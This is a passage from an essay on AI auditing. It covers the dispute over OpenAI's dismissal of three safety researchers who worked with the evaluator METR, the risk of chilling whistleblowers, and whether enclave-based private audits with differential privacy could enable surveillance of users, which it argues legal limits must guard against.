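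The researchers say OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing intellectual property. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

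OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their open letter describes. OpenAI also told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling wasn't limited to their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

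The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR, but OpenAI named METR as an assessor the following month. The three also warned of a chilling effect on colleagues, which could harm audits whichever account is true. An employee who can't tell helpful candour from a leak that could get them dismissed has good reason to say little. If staff at non-compliant developers have more to reveal than staff at compliant ones, their silence removes evidence that would have distinguished the two.

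A signed, written audit plan for what may leave the company would reduce this uncertainty, because an employee could point to the agreed list of inputs and outputs. OpenAI's November rules provide something similar for conversations, through approved contacts and formal confirmation, but the company also learns who is talking to the assessors. An employee who wants to report a manager needs a channel that the manager doesn't control. The Illinois law will require developers to establish whistleblower protections, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*.

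### Could private audits make surveillance easier?

The strongest objection on behalf of users is that a private audit makes it socially acceptable to examine everyone's conversations. Reading a million chats now requires many people and is likely to cause a scandal. An AI reader in an enclave can do it cheaply, and its operator can truthfully promise that no human sees them. But a government could use the same system to find users who criticise the police, instead of checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, and the hardware would provide the same protections. Age checks for websites raise the same fear, because a system introduced to protect children can also help track adults.

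Part of the reply is technical. An audit of a company needs facts such as how often its model fails, and rarely needs people's names. Both sides can restrict the output to a single count and add differential privacy. With a privacy budget of 0.1, as in the earlier chatbot example, a search for individual critics would be useless. If the operator has to publish the approved code, attestation would also let anyone who checks detect a change of program.

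However, these limits hold only while someone enforces them. A government that can order a company to run one program can also order it to run a different one and forbid it to publish the change. Differential privacy doesn't restrain an official who can switch it off. Legal protections therefore matter more than technical ones. A law that authorises private audits could limit them to companies' conduct, require public notice of every question, and bar the use of results against users.

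AI companies already hold their users' conversations and can often read them, so refusing to build private audit systems wouldn't keep those conversations private. The technology that lets an auditor check a log without reading it can also stop a company from reading its customers' chats. Whether private audits increase surveillance depends mostly on what they replace. Surveillance falls if a regulator gets one count from an enclave instead of a copy of the logs, but it rises if the enclave is used to examine conversations nobody would otherwise have examined, even if only a number leaves the enclave.
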